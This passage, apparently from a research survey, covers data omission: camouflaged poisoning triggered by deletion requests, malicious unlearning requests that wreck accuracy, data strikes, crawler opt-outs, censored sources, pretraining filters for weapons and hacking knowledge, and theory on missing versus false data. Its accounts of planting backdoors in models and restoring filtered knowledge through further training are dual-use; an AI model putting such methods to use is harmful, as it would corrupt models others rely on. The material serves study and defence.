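In the attack by Di and colleagues, the attacker contributes two sets of photos, all with correct labels and slightly altered pixels. The poison set, made with the gradient-matching method described earlier, pushes the model towards misclassifying one target photo. The camouflage set contains photos from the target's true class, altered to push the model back towards the right answer. A model trained on both sets classifies the target correctly. The attacker then asks the modeller to delete the camouflage set. After the modeller retrains on the remaining data, the model misclassifies the target.

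In a simple case the two sets cancel exactly. Suppose there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the loss on a record is −y × f(x), where y is the label and f(x) is the model's score. For each poison record, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The pair contributes

−y × f(x) + y × f(x) = 0

whatever the model's parameters are, so training proceeds as if neither record were there. A modeller could easily find identical photos with opposite labels, which is one reason Di and colleagues also developed the version with correct labels.

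On CIFAR-10, the poison and the camouflage each made up about 0.6% of the training set, or 300 photos. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four types of network and about 30% of the time in two others. In a handful of trials on Imagenette, a set of larger photos, the whole attack succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, even though it altered about 13% of the training photos. However, an attacker can test the attack beforehand with different random seeds and submit only a version that works.

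The attacker can also choose when the attack takes effect. Di and colleagues give the example of a platform whose filter starts to classify an offensive picture of a politician as safe just before an election. Better unlearning doesn't help, because the attack works even when the modeller removes the camouflage perfectly. The modeller could repeat every safety test after each deletion, but those tests are unlikely to include the photo the attacker targeted.

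The remaining option is to find the poison before training. Di and colleagues report that the poison and camouflage photos had similar features, so filters based on features would miss them. They acknowledge that a newer defence against gradient matching might work. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes another attack through unlearning that uses harmless-looking data. None of the passive poison detectors tested in the paper found that data.

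Other researchers have also poisoned training data to plant backdoors that deletion requests activate, as in *UBA-Inf*. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker can prepare the data without access to the provider's model, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) uses only correctly labelled examples.

### Deletion requests that ruin a model

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, attacked the approximate methods, focusing on gradient ascent, which takes a step that increases the loss on the unwanted record. For the numbers 1 to 10, a step of 0.1 against the number 10 moves the guess from 5.5 to 5.05, close to the true mean of 5.0 without it. But gradient ascent doesn't check whether the record was ever in the table, so a request to delete the number 1,000 moves the guess to about −94. Retraining from scratch would leave the guess at 5.5, because there is no such record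 to remove.

An attacker with full access to the model asks the modeller to delete images that look like training images but contain small, calculated changes. After a request to delete ten such images, accuracy on the rest of the CIFAR-10 training set was 91 points lower on average than after an honest request. On ImageNet, ten images lowered accuracy by 32 points on average and 100 images by 97. An attacker who could only query the model's loss also did serious damage, but the paper reports the maximum drop on CIFAR-10 inconsistently, as 42 points in a table and 89.6 in the text.

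One remedy is to check that each image was in the training set. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because an honest user may have only a compressed copy. Huang and colleagues tested six checks that measure how far an image is from the stored originals, using four kinds of image fingerprint, a learned measure of visual similarity and a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Most worked fairly well against attackers who altered the images freely. But when the attacker kept the changes small, most of the checks tended to rate the malicious images as closer to the originals than the honest compressed copies were. A threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would then also accept the malicious images.

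A stronger protocol uses the submitted image only to find the most similar stored one, then unlearns the stored image, so the altered pixels never reach the model. However, the modeller has to keep all the training images, and the attacker can still choose which genuine ones to withdraw. Huang and colleagues tried withdrawing 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 photos. The model misclassified 3.8% of the remaining training photos after an ordinary request, but 30.9% after the worst request.

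That last attack only withdraws data, but it works mostly because gradient ascent is a crude way to unlearn. Retraining without ten of 50,000 photos should hardly change overall accuracy, although Huang and colleagues found that even exact unlearning becomes more sensitive when the attacker can withdraw many records. They considered the practical risk low in 2024 because few services had deployed unlearning, whereas *UBA-Inf* describes unlearning as widely supported in cloud products.

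### Access and evidence

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking updates | Control of part of the network, copies of the shared model and examples from the target group | Clients that repeatedly fail to reply |
| Reordering data | Control of the software or storage that feeds the model | An order that doesn't match the modeller's random seed |
| Withdrawing records | The ability to submit deletion requests and, for camouflaged poison, to contribute data before training | Who asked for which deletion, and when |

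Withdrawing data requires less privileged access than dropping or reordering it, since an ordinary user may be able to contribute data and later ask for its deletion. But many withdrawal attacks also require detailed knowledge of the model.

In a system as small as the one in the experiments, the server should be able to spot blocked clients by logging replies. With 60 clients, ten selections per round and 170 rounds after the attack starts, it would ask each client for an update about 28 times. Even if an honest client failed to reply half the time, the chance of it failing 28 times in a row would be about one in 270 million. In a system with millions of phones, each phone may take part only once, so the server would have to compare reply rates between regions or groups.

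Counting the records won't reveal a pure reordering attack, because every record is present. To detect one, the modeller has to log the order in which records arrive, and the attacker must not be able to edit that log. If compromised software feeds the model and also writes the log, it can log the expected order while feeding the records in a different one.

Deletion requests leave a clear record, but a malicious request can look just like an honest one. If the law requires the modeller to erase the camouflage photos completely, that also destroys evidence, because investigators can then examine only the poison and cannot reconstruct how the two sets worked together.

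## What do models lose when users, publishers, states or developers withhold data?

The omission attacks described so far hide chosen records or entries in a single data set. Whole sources or subjects can also disappear from training data, for example when a newspaper blocks AI companies or a government bans a topic. People who withhold data on this scale may want better terms from a company or a safer model, and most aren't trying to lead a model to a false conclusion. How much the model loses depends largely on whether the same information is available elsewhere.

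### Users on strike

In a data strike, users pressure a company by withholding their data while still using its service. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this with two public collections of film ratings, one with a million ratings from 6,040 people and one with 20 million. They deleted the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, retrained a recommender system, and measured how many of the films each person liked appeared near the top of their recommendations.

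With all the data, the system trained on the smaller collection found 77.4% of those films. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%. Ranking films by their average rating, without personalisation, finds about 76%, so the strike removed about half the benefit of personalisation.

| Benefit of personalisation lost in a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
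| Users not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger collection, the strike mostly hurt the strikers themselves. The system had no record of their tastes, so it could only offer them the films with the best average ratings. Other users lost little, probably because many people with similar tastes had left their ratings in. The strike would have to include 77% of users before the others lost as much as they did in the smaller collection.

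Vincent and colleagues consider a 30% turnout realistic because surveys in Europe and the US found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. Those figures cover every cause and company, so a single strike would probably attract far fewer people.

A data strike by similar people mainly affects others like them, as with the blocked devices in federated learning. When half of the women withheld their ratings, the system's score fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When half of the under-18s did so, the effect on the remaining under-18s was nine times the effect on other users.

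A strike achieves little if the company keeps using a model trained on the old data. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that success depends on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

### Users who change their data instead

Users can have much more influence if they alter their data together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied this in a group that makes up a fraction of a platform's users, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Technically the group is poisoning the data, although its members may only want fairer treatment.

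Suppose freelancers want a classifier to assign a certain skill to any CV that contains a rare symbol. They add the symbol to their own CVs and change the label to that skill. If the platform trains the best possible classifier for the data it receives, the share of CVs that get the wanted label once someone adds the symbol is at least

1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the symbol. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much more strongly those CVs point to another label. If ξ is 0.01%, a group of 0.1% of users is enough for 90% success.

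In experiments with 25,000 training CVs, altering fewer than 125 (0.5%) was enough. When participants could change only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the CVs that already had the wanted label, or between 1% and 5% of the data set, depending on the skill. Even then, the skill didn't reliably become the model's top prediction.

Making a classifier ignore something is harder. A group of video makers might want a platform to stop taking a video's length into account. They can label their own videos as if the length were unknown, and the guaranteed success is then

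1 − 2τ × (1 − α)/α

where τ measures how much the length normally changes the probability of each label. With τ = 5%, the formula guarantees 90% success only if half of all users take part. Here, unlike with a rare symbol or a backdoor trigger, everyone else's data contradicts what the group wants the model to learn.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who promote a song by choosing the order of tracks in their playlists. This leaves the quality of recommendations largely unchanged. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) reports that when several groups act at once, the result depends on their sizes and on how far their aims agree. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds on a group's success when its members follow the plan imperfectly.

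### Publishers who block crawlers

AI developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the file. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reported that in less than a year, websites had used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other major training sets. Nearly 45% of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service contained some restriction.

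More recent figures vary with the choice of sites, and news sites block the most. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI-training crawler. IPTC, a news-industry standards body, found in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it surveyed blocked the crawler that supplies Common Crawl. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, gives a similar figure for the world's top sites in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

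The share is much lower among all the sites that use Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) put it at 17%, while fewer than 1% turned away search engines. Blocking isn't always the publisher's decision. In July, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare would block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements from 15 September.

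Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose misinformation makes up 5% of all news text, and the sites that block crawlers are as large as the others. If the training data lost every page from sites that block at least one crawler, the share of misinformation would rise to about 11%. The real increase should be smaller, because a site that blocks one crawler may admit others.

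Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies it has already made. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a data set built from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt, and still found Common Crawl's crawler named in 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files. Many owners probably blocked the crawler after it had archived their pages. Models can then learn from a site's old articles but not its new ones, and *Consent in Crisis* warns that restrictions will bias training data towards older content.

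### The cost of respecting opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer respects these blocks. They made two filtered versions of a large set of educational web pages. The first excluded every site that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. The second also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each of the three versions, including the original.

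| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% |

The second model's slight lead comes from a single test. Without that test, it is 0.3 points behind the first, which is still a very small difference.

Removing the news sites made so little difference partly because other websites republish their articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with *New York Times* pages. Removing opted-out sites, including the newspaper's own, cut the share of these documents by only a quarter, from 0.354% of the data set to 0.267%.

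The model trained without opted-out sites correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions about details in the newspaper's articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with those sites. Fan and colleagues count this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 14 correct answers could easily be chance.

The evidence of a loss is stronger for medicine. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites without blocks and trained it on 100 billion more. Adding pages from the main medical sites that had opted out raised its score on one medical test from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news or mathematics pages instead changed the first score by no more than 0.2 points. The gain was smaller or absent when the model had trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, so such losses may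 not show up in small experiments. They also found that models trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead.

### Censored sources

Censors remove particular subjects, whereas a publisher usually withholds its articles regardless of subject. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) describes how censorship affected Chinese training data. China's blocking of Chinese-language Wikipedia strengthened a domestic substitute, Baidu Baike, which had 16 million entries by 2019. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng, although Chinese Wikipedia covered both. Researchers still increasingly used Baidu Baike to build language software, perhaps because it was much larger than Chinese Wikipedia.

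Nobody outside the company can say how many pages are missing because of censorship. Censorship also affects how editors write the existing pages. A model trained on the encyclopedia may therefore learn an account that is both incomplete and distorted, and it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing the encyclopedia with Wikipedia.

Language-model developers have continued to use Baidu's encyclopedia. *YuLan* (2024) describes a model whose pretraining data included both that encyclopedia and Wikipedia. Combining the two can fill some of the gaps, because Wikipedia has pages on subjects that Baidu leaves out.

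A chatbot may also avoid a subject that its pretraining data covered well, because later training taught it to refuse questions about it. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The model therefore probably has the information. Its Chinese training text may have omitted or distorted the sensitive subjects, or Moonshot may have trained the model to avoid them mainly in Chinese.

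CAISI's result doesn't show which of these happened. One way to find out is to test the model in Chinese before its instruction and refusal training. If it continued a text about the 1989 crackdown accurately at that stage, the later training would be responsible for the silence.

### Developers who filter on purpose

Developers sometimes withhold dangerous material from their own models' training data. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Refusal training offers little protection for these models because a user can reverse it.

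In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms from a list based on scientific papers about the subject. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In the final stage, a second version of the filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents, which reduced the share discarded from 9.4% to 5.0%. The checking took less than 1% as much computation as training.

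To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about less dangerous facts as a proxy for the dangerous ones. The original questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model saw and rated one answer at a time. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

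They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models largely resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models given existing safeguards after training. But 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the original training data, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the project that supplied their test questions and papers cost more than $200,000.

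Filtering didn't help when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models fail even with the summary. No defence withstood further training combined with a summary in the prompt.

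The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about the subject. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary and style of biology from the false documents.

### When hacking skill survived the filter

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of an open-weight model.

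| Model | Real software flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, perhaps partly because they were made late in training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If that base had already learned from text about cyberattacks, removing such text from the later stages couldn't remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

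Kimi K3's low score may itself have come from missing data. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was good at programming but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, which would leave few examples in Fable's outputs. If so, further training was enough to close most of the gap.

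### Removing a source or removing a subject

A model that loses one source can still learn the same information from others. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents, each on a different website, and 8% of websites opt out regardless of subject. About 18 copies remain on average, and the chance of losing all 20 is practically zero. A filter that removes 95% of documents on the subject would leave one copy on average, and none in 36% of cases.

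Opt-outs by news publishers resemble the first case, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* resembles the second. Medicine may fall in between if few other pages repeat the details on the specialist sites that opted out.

Counting copies works less well for skills than for facts. Exploiting a software flaw requires understanding programs, finding errors and testing ideas, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming work. Removing texts about attacks therefore leaves most of that training in place. A fact about a particular virus is harder to reconstruct from general knowledge.

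O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. In line with this distinction, they found that filtering toxic content out of training data didn't consistently make models harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. But they present the distinction as a hypothesis, and they tested only one area of knowledge, in models much smaller than Moonshot's.

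Their experiments also suggest a way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or only withholds it. When they trained the models a little further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the suppressed knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, because Wikipedia text on other subjects couldn't supply what they had never learned. Someone with the parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking could try the same with harmless Chinese text that doesn't mention the events of 1989. If the model then answered accurately about those events, it must have had the information already. If it didn't, it might still have the information, because a habit of refusing could have survived the extra training.

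## Is missing data easier to withstand than false data?

Missing data can't be harder to handle than false data if the attacker can reach the same entries in both cases, because a modeller can fill each gap with an arbitrary number and then use a method that tolerates false values. But this wastes information, since a gap, unlike a false value, shows which entry the attacker touched. How much this information helps depends mostly on whether the attacker can remove nearly all of some kinds of true data.

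### One column of numbers

Suppose a column holds very many values that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The modeller wants to know the mean, and the attacker can hide any 10% of the values.

Suppose a population's mean is either 0 or 0.25, and the two possible bell curves overlap by 90%. In either case, the attacker can hide the 10% of values that fall outside the overlap. The modeller then receives the same visible values and the same number of gaps in both cases, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.125 in one of them, however many records are collected.

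If the attacker can instead replace 10% of the values, the two populations can be about 0.5 apart, because the attacker can move each population's data halfway towards the other's. The unavoidable error rises to about 0.25. False values are therefore twice as harmful as missing ones here, but both errors grow in proportion to the share of values the attacker can remove or replace. Most of the theorems below ignore constant factors such as this factor of two.

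### Gaps throughout a regression table

Diakonikolas and colleagues asked the same question about linear regression, where

y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + noise

The d predictors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The error is ‖β̂ − β‖, the square root of the summed squared errors in the coefficients. The predictors explain ‖β‖² of the outcome's variance. The attacker may erase or replace up to a share η of each column.

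They compared three methods that all tolerate false values:

- The first treats a record with any false entry as entirely false and uses an existing robust regression method. Its error is of order ηdσ, but it works only if ηd is below 0.49, because a share of about ηd of the records may contain a false entry.
- The second estimates each coefficient separately. With independent predictors, β_j is the average of y × x_j, so the modeller can average these products after trimming the extremes. The error is of order η√d × √(‖β‖² + σ²).
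- The third ignores the data and answers zero for every coefficient, so its error is ‖β‖.

The main theorem shows that no method can beat the best of these three by more than a constant factor, even when the attacker only erases data.

| Share of each column, η | Size of the coefficients | Smallest possible error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.49/d | ‖β‖ at least √d × σ | ηdσ |
| Below 0.49/d | ‖β‖ between σ and √d × σ | η√d‖β‖ |
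| 0.49/d to 7/√d | ‖β‖ at least σ | η√d‖β‖ |
| Below 7/√d | ‖β‖ between η√d × σ and σ | η√dσ |
| Below 7/√d | ‖β‖ below η√d × σ | ‖β‖ |
| 7/√d or more | any | ‖β‖ |

Up to constants, the lowest achievable error is the same for false values as for missing ones, so knowing where the gaps are gives the modeller no general advantage. The proof does not settle only a narrow range, where η is around 1/d and the coefficients are strong.

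With d = 10,000 predictors, √d is 100. If the predictors explain half of the variance and the attacker erases 0.1% of each column, the error is roughly a tenth of ‖β‖. Once the attacker erases 7% or more of each column, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than estimating every coefficient as zero. This holds even without noise, when 10,000 complete records would be enough to calculate every coefficient exactly.

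Robust regression does much better when the attacker corrupts whole records than when the damage is scattered across them. It can tolerate corruption in almost half the records, and the best achievable error doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients. The modeller makes a rough estimate, subtracts its predictions from the outcomes, and solves the smaller problem that remains. Scattered damage defeats this method. With 10,000 columns and η = 0.1%, the average record can have ten damaged entries, and a single one can spoil its prediction. Diakonikolas and colleagues' lower bounds show that no other method avoids this problem.

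In these proofs, the attacker can succeed by hiding only predictors, as long as it can see the outcomes when choosing which predictors to hide.

### Why so few deletions are enough

As in the example with two bell curves, the proof starts with two different possible truths and deletes the entries in which their data differ.

In the simplest case, there is no noise and the coefficients are either all 1 or all −1, so the outcome is either the sum of the predictors or minus that sum. With 10,000 predictors, the sum is about 80 away from zero on average. If a record's outcome is 80, its predictors add up to 80 when the coefficients are all 1 and to −80 when they are all −1.

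The attacker pairs each record with an imaginary one from the other truth that has the same outcome and matches it in as many entries as possible. Going from 80 to −80 requires a change of 160. A typical entry is about 0.8 in size, so switching the sign of about 100 positive entries would be enough. Both sets of records must also stay normally distributed, and Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a pair then has to differ in at most 161 entries on average. The attacker deletes the entries that differ. The rest of the table looks the same under both truths, so any answer is wrong by at least ‖β‖ under one of them.

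An average of 161 out of 10,000 entries is 1.6%, so the 7% in the theorem is more than the attacker needs on average. In general, the sum of d entries is typically about √d in size, so the attacker has to delete around √d of them, a share of about 1/√d.

For a smaller budget, the proof compares two possible true coefficient vectors that differ slightly, in only half of their coefficients. The attacker can still make the data from the two look alike, which gives the error of order η√d‖β‖ in the middle of the table.

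Gaps can be much easier to handle than false values when the columns are related. Suppose the third column is always the sum of the first two. A modeller can recalculate any one missing entry from the other two. A false entry breaks the sum, but the modeller can't tell which of the three is wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that earlier methods for estimating means from tables with erased entries relied heavily on knowing where the gaps were, and handled false entries only in special cases. In their own regression problem, the predictors are independent, so the others give no information about a missing one.

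### When every value keeps a chance of being seen

The answer is different under realisable contamination, where the attacker controls only a random share ε of the records and each of the rest is visible with probability q. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, every value has between a 72% and an 82% chance of being visible, whatever rule the attacker uses.

Ma and colleagues studied how well a modeller can estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ². They describe the contamination by κ = ε/(q(1 − ε)), which is 0.139 in this case. For n = 10,000 records, the contamination adds the following to the squared error, up to constants:

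- if the attacker's share may contain false values, σ²κ² ≈ 0.019σ²
- if the attacker can only hide true values, σ² × (ln(1 + κ))² / ln(nq(1 − ε)) ≈ 0.002σ²

Ordinary sampling error adds about 0.0001σ² to both. Because the constants are unknown, the true ratio may not be close to ten. More importantly, n appears only in the second formula. With hidden values, the estimate is consistent, which means that a large enough sample brings it as close to the true mean as the modeller likes, whereas with false values the error never falls below a fixed level, however large the sample.

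The improvement is very slow, however. Halving the 0.002σ² requires squaring nq(1 − ε), which takes about 72 million records instead of 10,000.

A modeller can also tolerate more contamination when values are only hidden. The estimate then remains consistent for any fixed ε below 100%, whereas if values may be false, the error has no limit once ε reaches q/(1 + q), or 44% in this example.

### Finding the mean in the tails

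Consistency is possible because the ratio between two bell curves with different means grows without limit in the tails, while the attacker can vary the visible share only between 72% and 82%.

For example, suppose a modeller guesses a mean that is 0.1 standard deviations too high. If the guess were right, more values would be visible beyond about 1.35 standard deviations above the true mean than actually are, even if the attacker had hidden as many as the model allows, so the modeller can reject it. The error shrinks so slowly because, to reject a guess that is only 0.03 standard deviations too high, the modeller has to look beyond 4.35 standard deviations, and only about one value in 150,000 lies that far up.

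One consistent estimate is the average of the largest and smallest visible values, which the modeller can calculate without knowing ε or q. This estimate depends on every visible value being true, because a single false value of 1,000 would move it to about 500. Ma and colleagues also give a more accurate method, which tries different means and picks the one for which some permitted way of hiding values comes closest to reproducing the data.

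With 10,000 records, neither method has a clear advantage over the ordinary average of the visible values. The attacker can shift that average by at most 0.052σ, by showing 82% of the values above the mean and 72% of those below it. The squared error from this shift is 0.0027σ², not much more than the theoretical 0.002σ². But the 0.0027σ² doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

The tail method also requires knowing the exact shape of the distribution. The table gives the contamination term for the same ε and q, again up to constants.

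| What the modeller knows about the values | False values allowed | Values only hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variance | 0.019σ² | 0.002σ², shrinking with n |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | 0.038σ² | 0.019σ² |
| Finite variance only | 0.139σ² | 0.019σ² |

In the last two rows, consistency is no longer possible, but hidden values still do less harm than false ones. Incomes belong in the last row because they are far from normal. For the income survey described earlier, with ε = 0.25 and q = 0.8, the worst-case term is about 0.17σ² for hidden values and 0.42σ² for false ones.

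### If the modeller doesn't know how much is missing on purpose

A modeller rarely knows ε, q or σ. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow a valid confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution can be without this knowledge.

If all gaps are completely random and the modeller knows this, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the modeller knows σ but not how many gaps are random, the width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln n), even when all the gaps happen to be random. The modeller therefore loses precision merely because an attacker might have chosen some of the gaps. For 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/√(ln n) is 0.33.

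If σ is also unknown, the interval stops shrinking altogether. Suppose half of the entries are blank and the visible half follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the gaps are random, the population has the same mean. But the population could also have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.5 if the attacker hid values selectively, including almost all of those far from the centre. Both explanations fit the visible data equally well.

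### The cost of many columns

With many columns, consistency also becomes expensive to compute. Verchand and colleagues studied records with d normal columns that are either fully visible or fully hidden, and asked how many records a modeller needs to bring the error in the mean down to ρ standard deviations. For a fixed ε, the answers are roughly

- d × e^(1/ρ²) records with unlimited computing time
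- d^(1/ρ²) records for several well-known families of fast algorithms

Both formulas leave out constants, including some in the exponents. Taken literally, with 100 columns and ρ = 0.5, they give about 5,500 and 100 million records, respectively.

The method that needs fewer records has to check the tails in a huge number of directions, because the estimate could be wrong along any combination of columns. Ma and colleagues' version uses up to 9^d directions for d columns, or about 10⁹⁵ for 100 columns.

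Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, reached a similar conclusion independently of the number of directions a method searches. Their attacker shifts the mean along one secret direction and then hides values so that the first m moments along it (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of an unshifted bell curve. A fast algorithm that looks only at such averages sees nothing unusual until it reaches higher moments, and with d columns there are around d^m combinations to check. The attacker can match roughly

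m ≈ (ln(1/(1 − ε))/ρ)²

moments. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is about 4.4, and halving ρ makes it four times as large.

They also designed an algorithm that needs nearly as few records as this bound allows. It uses the moments to find a small set of suspicious directions and then searches only those. The number of directions doesn't grow with d, but the running time rises extremely fast as ρ gets smaller. The lower bounds in both papers cover only particular families of algorithms, including statistical-query algorithms, so they are strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast method exists.

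### Why regression avoids the search

The same gap between fast and slow methods doesn't appear in regression when whole records are visible or hidden, even if the attacker's rule depends on both the predictors and the outcome. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. Verchand and colleagues raise the residuals to a higher even power, 2k. With unlimited data, the error is then at most of order

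σ × (ε/(1 − ε)) / √k

Setting k = 1 gives least squares, with an error of about 0.11σ for ε = 0.1. Increasing k to 4 roughly halves the error. A higher power gives more weight to the largest residuals, which are in the tails, where wrong coefficients are easiest to notice. In a finite sample, k can't be too large, because a few extreme records would then determine the result.

This loss is convex, so it has a single lowest point that software can find by moving downhill from anywhere. The corresponding calculation for a mean is slow because it has to search for the direction in which the high powers are largest. The number of records the regression method needs is within a small factor of the theoretical minimum. The guarantee weakens as ε approaches 100%.

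False data can be easier to handle than hidden data if the false values must follow a pattern. Verchand and colleagues describe a model in which each false record has the wrong centre but the same normal noise as a true one, like readings from a badly calibrated sensor. The modeller can then estimate the mean consistently with roughly d/ρ² + e^(1/ρ²) records. When d is large, this is far fewer than hidden values require, and fast methods need only slightly more.

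### Which assumption makes the difference

Diakonikolas and colleagues found missing values as harmful as false ones when the attacker chooses which entries to hide, but Ma and colleagues found them much less harmful when the attacker has to leave every value a minimum chance of being seen.

In the single-column example, the true mean was 0.25, and the attacker made it look like 0 by hiding only 10% of the values overall. But at 4 standard deviations above zero, only 38% of the values were still visible, and further out almost none were. Realisable contamination with ε = 0.1 and q = 1 would keep at least 90% visible everywhere, including in the tails.

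The two sets of theorems also differ in what data is missing. Diakonikolas and colleagues let the attacker remove individual values from any column, while the high-dimensional results for realisable contamination mostly concern the loss of whole records. Verchand and colleagues extended their estimates of means to data with several patterns of missing values. Their guaranteed error grows with the number of patterns, and d columns allow 2^d patterns. They left open the question of the best possible error when there are several patterns.

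Even gaps that are missing at random (MAR) can make estimation impossible if values have no guaranteed minimum chance of being visible. Ma and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two biased coins and recording in a third column whether the results differ. If they differ, the attacker hides both. If they match, the attacker hides one at random. The chance of each gap depends only on the third column, which is always visible, so the data are MAR. But if one coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%, no amount of data can show which is which, because swapping the coins would not change the probability of any visible row.

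### When the tails are gone

Truncation is a more extreme form of hiding that removes every value inside some region and leaves the rest visible. The hospital in the earlier example, which never reports patients over 80, truncates its data by age.

A modeller can't use the tails if they may be missing entirely, but the visible part of the curve keeps its true shape because the attacker hides nothing there. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the height at 1 is 61% of the height at 0 if the mean is 0, and 78% if the mean is 0.25. A modeller who knows that both points are in the visible part can work out the mean from their relative heights, even if every value above 1 is missing.

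But the modeller has to know something about the hidden region. According to Verchand and colleagues, earlier research found efficient methods for cases where the modeller can check whether any given value would be visible. Estimation is impossible if the region is unknown and can have any shape. If it is unknown but simple, estimation is possible in principle, but the known families of fast algorithms may again need an enormous number of records.

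### When extra true data does harm

Realisable contamination can also be described as an attacker revealing values instead of hiding them. In the example with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a random 72% of the values are always visible, and the attacker decides which others to reveal. The average of the random 72% would be unbiased. By revealing extra values only above the mean, the attacker raises the average by 0.052σ, giving the modeller more true data but a worse estimate. Discarding the extra values would remove the bias, but the modeller can't tell which they are.

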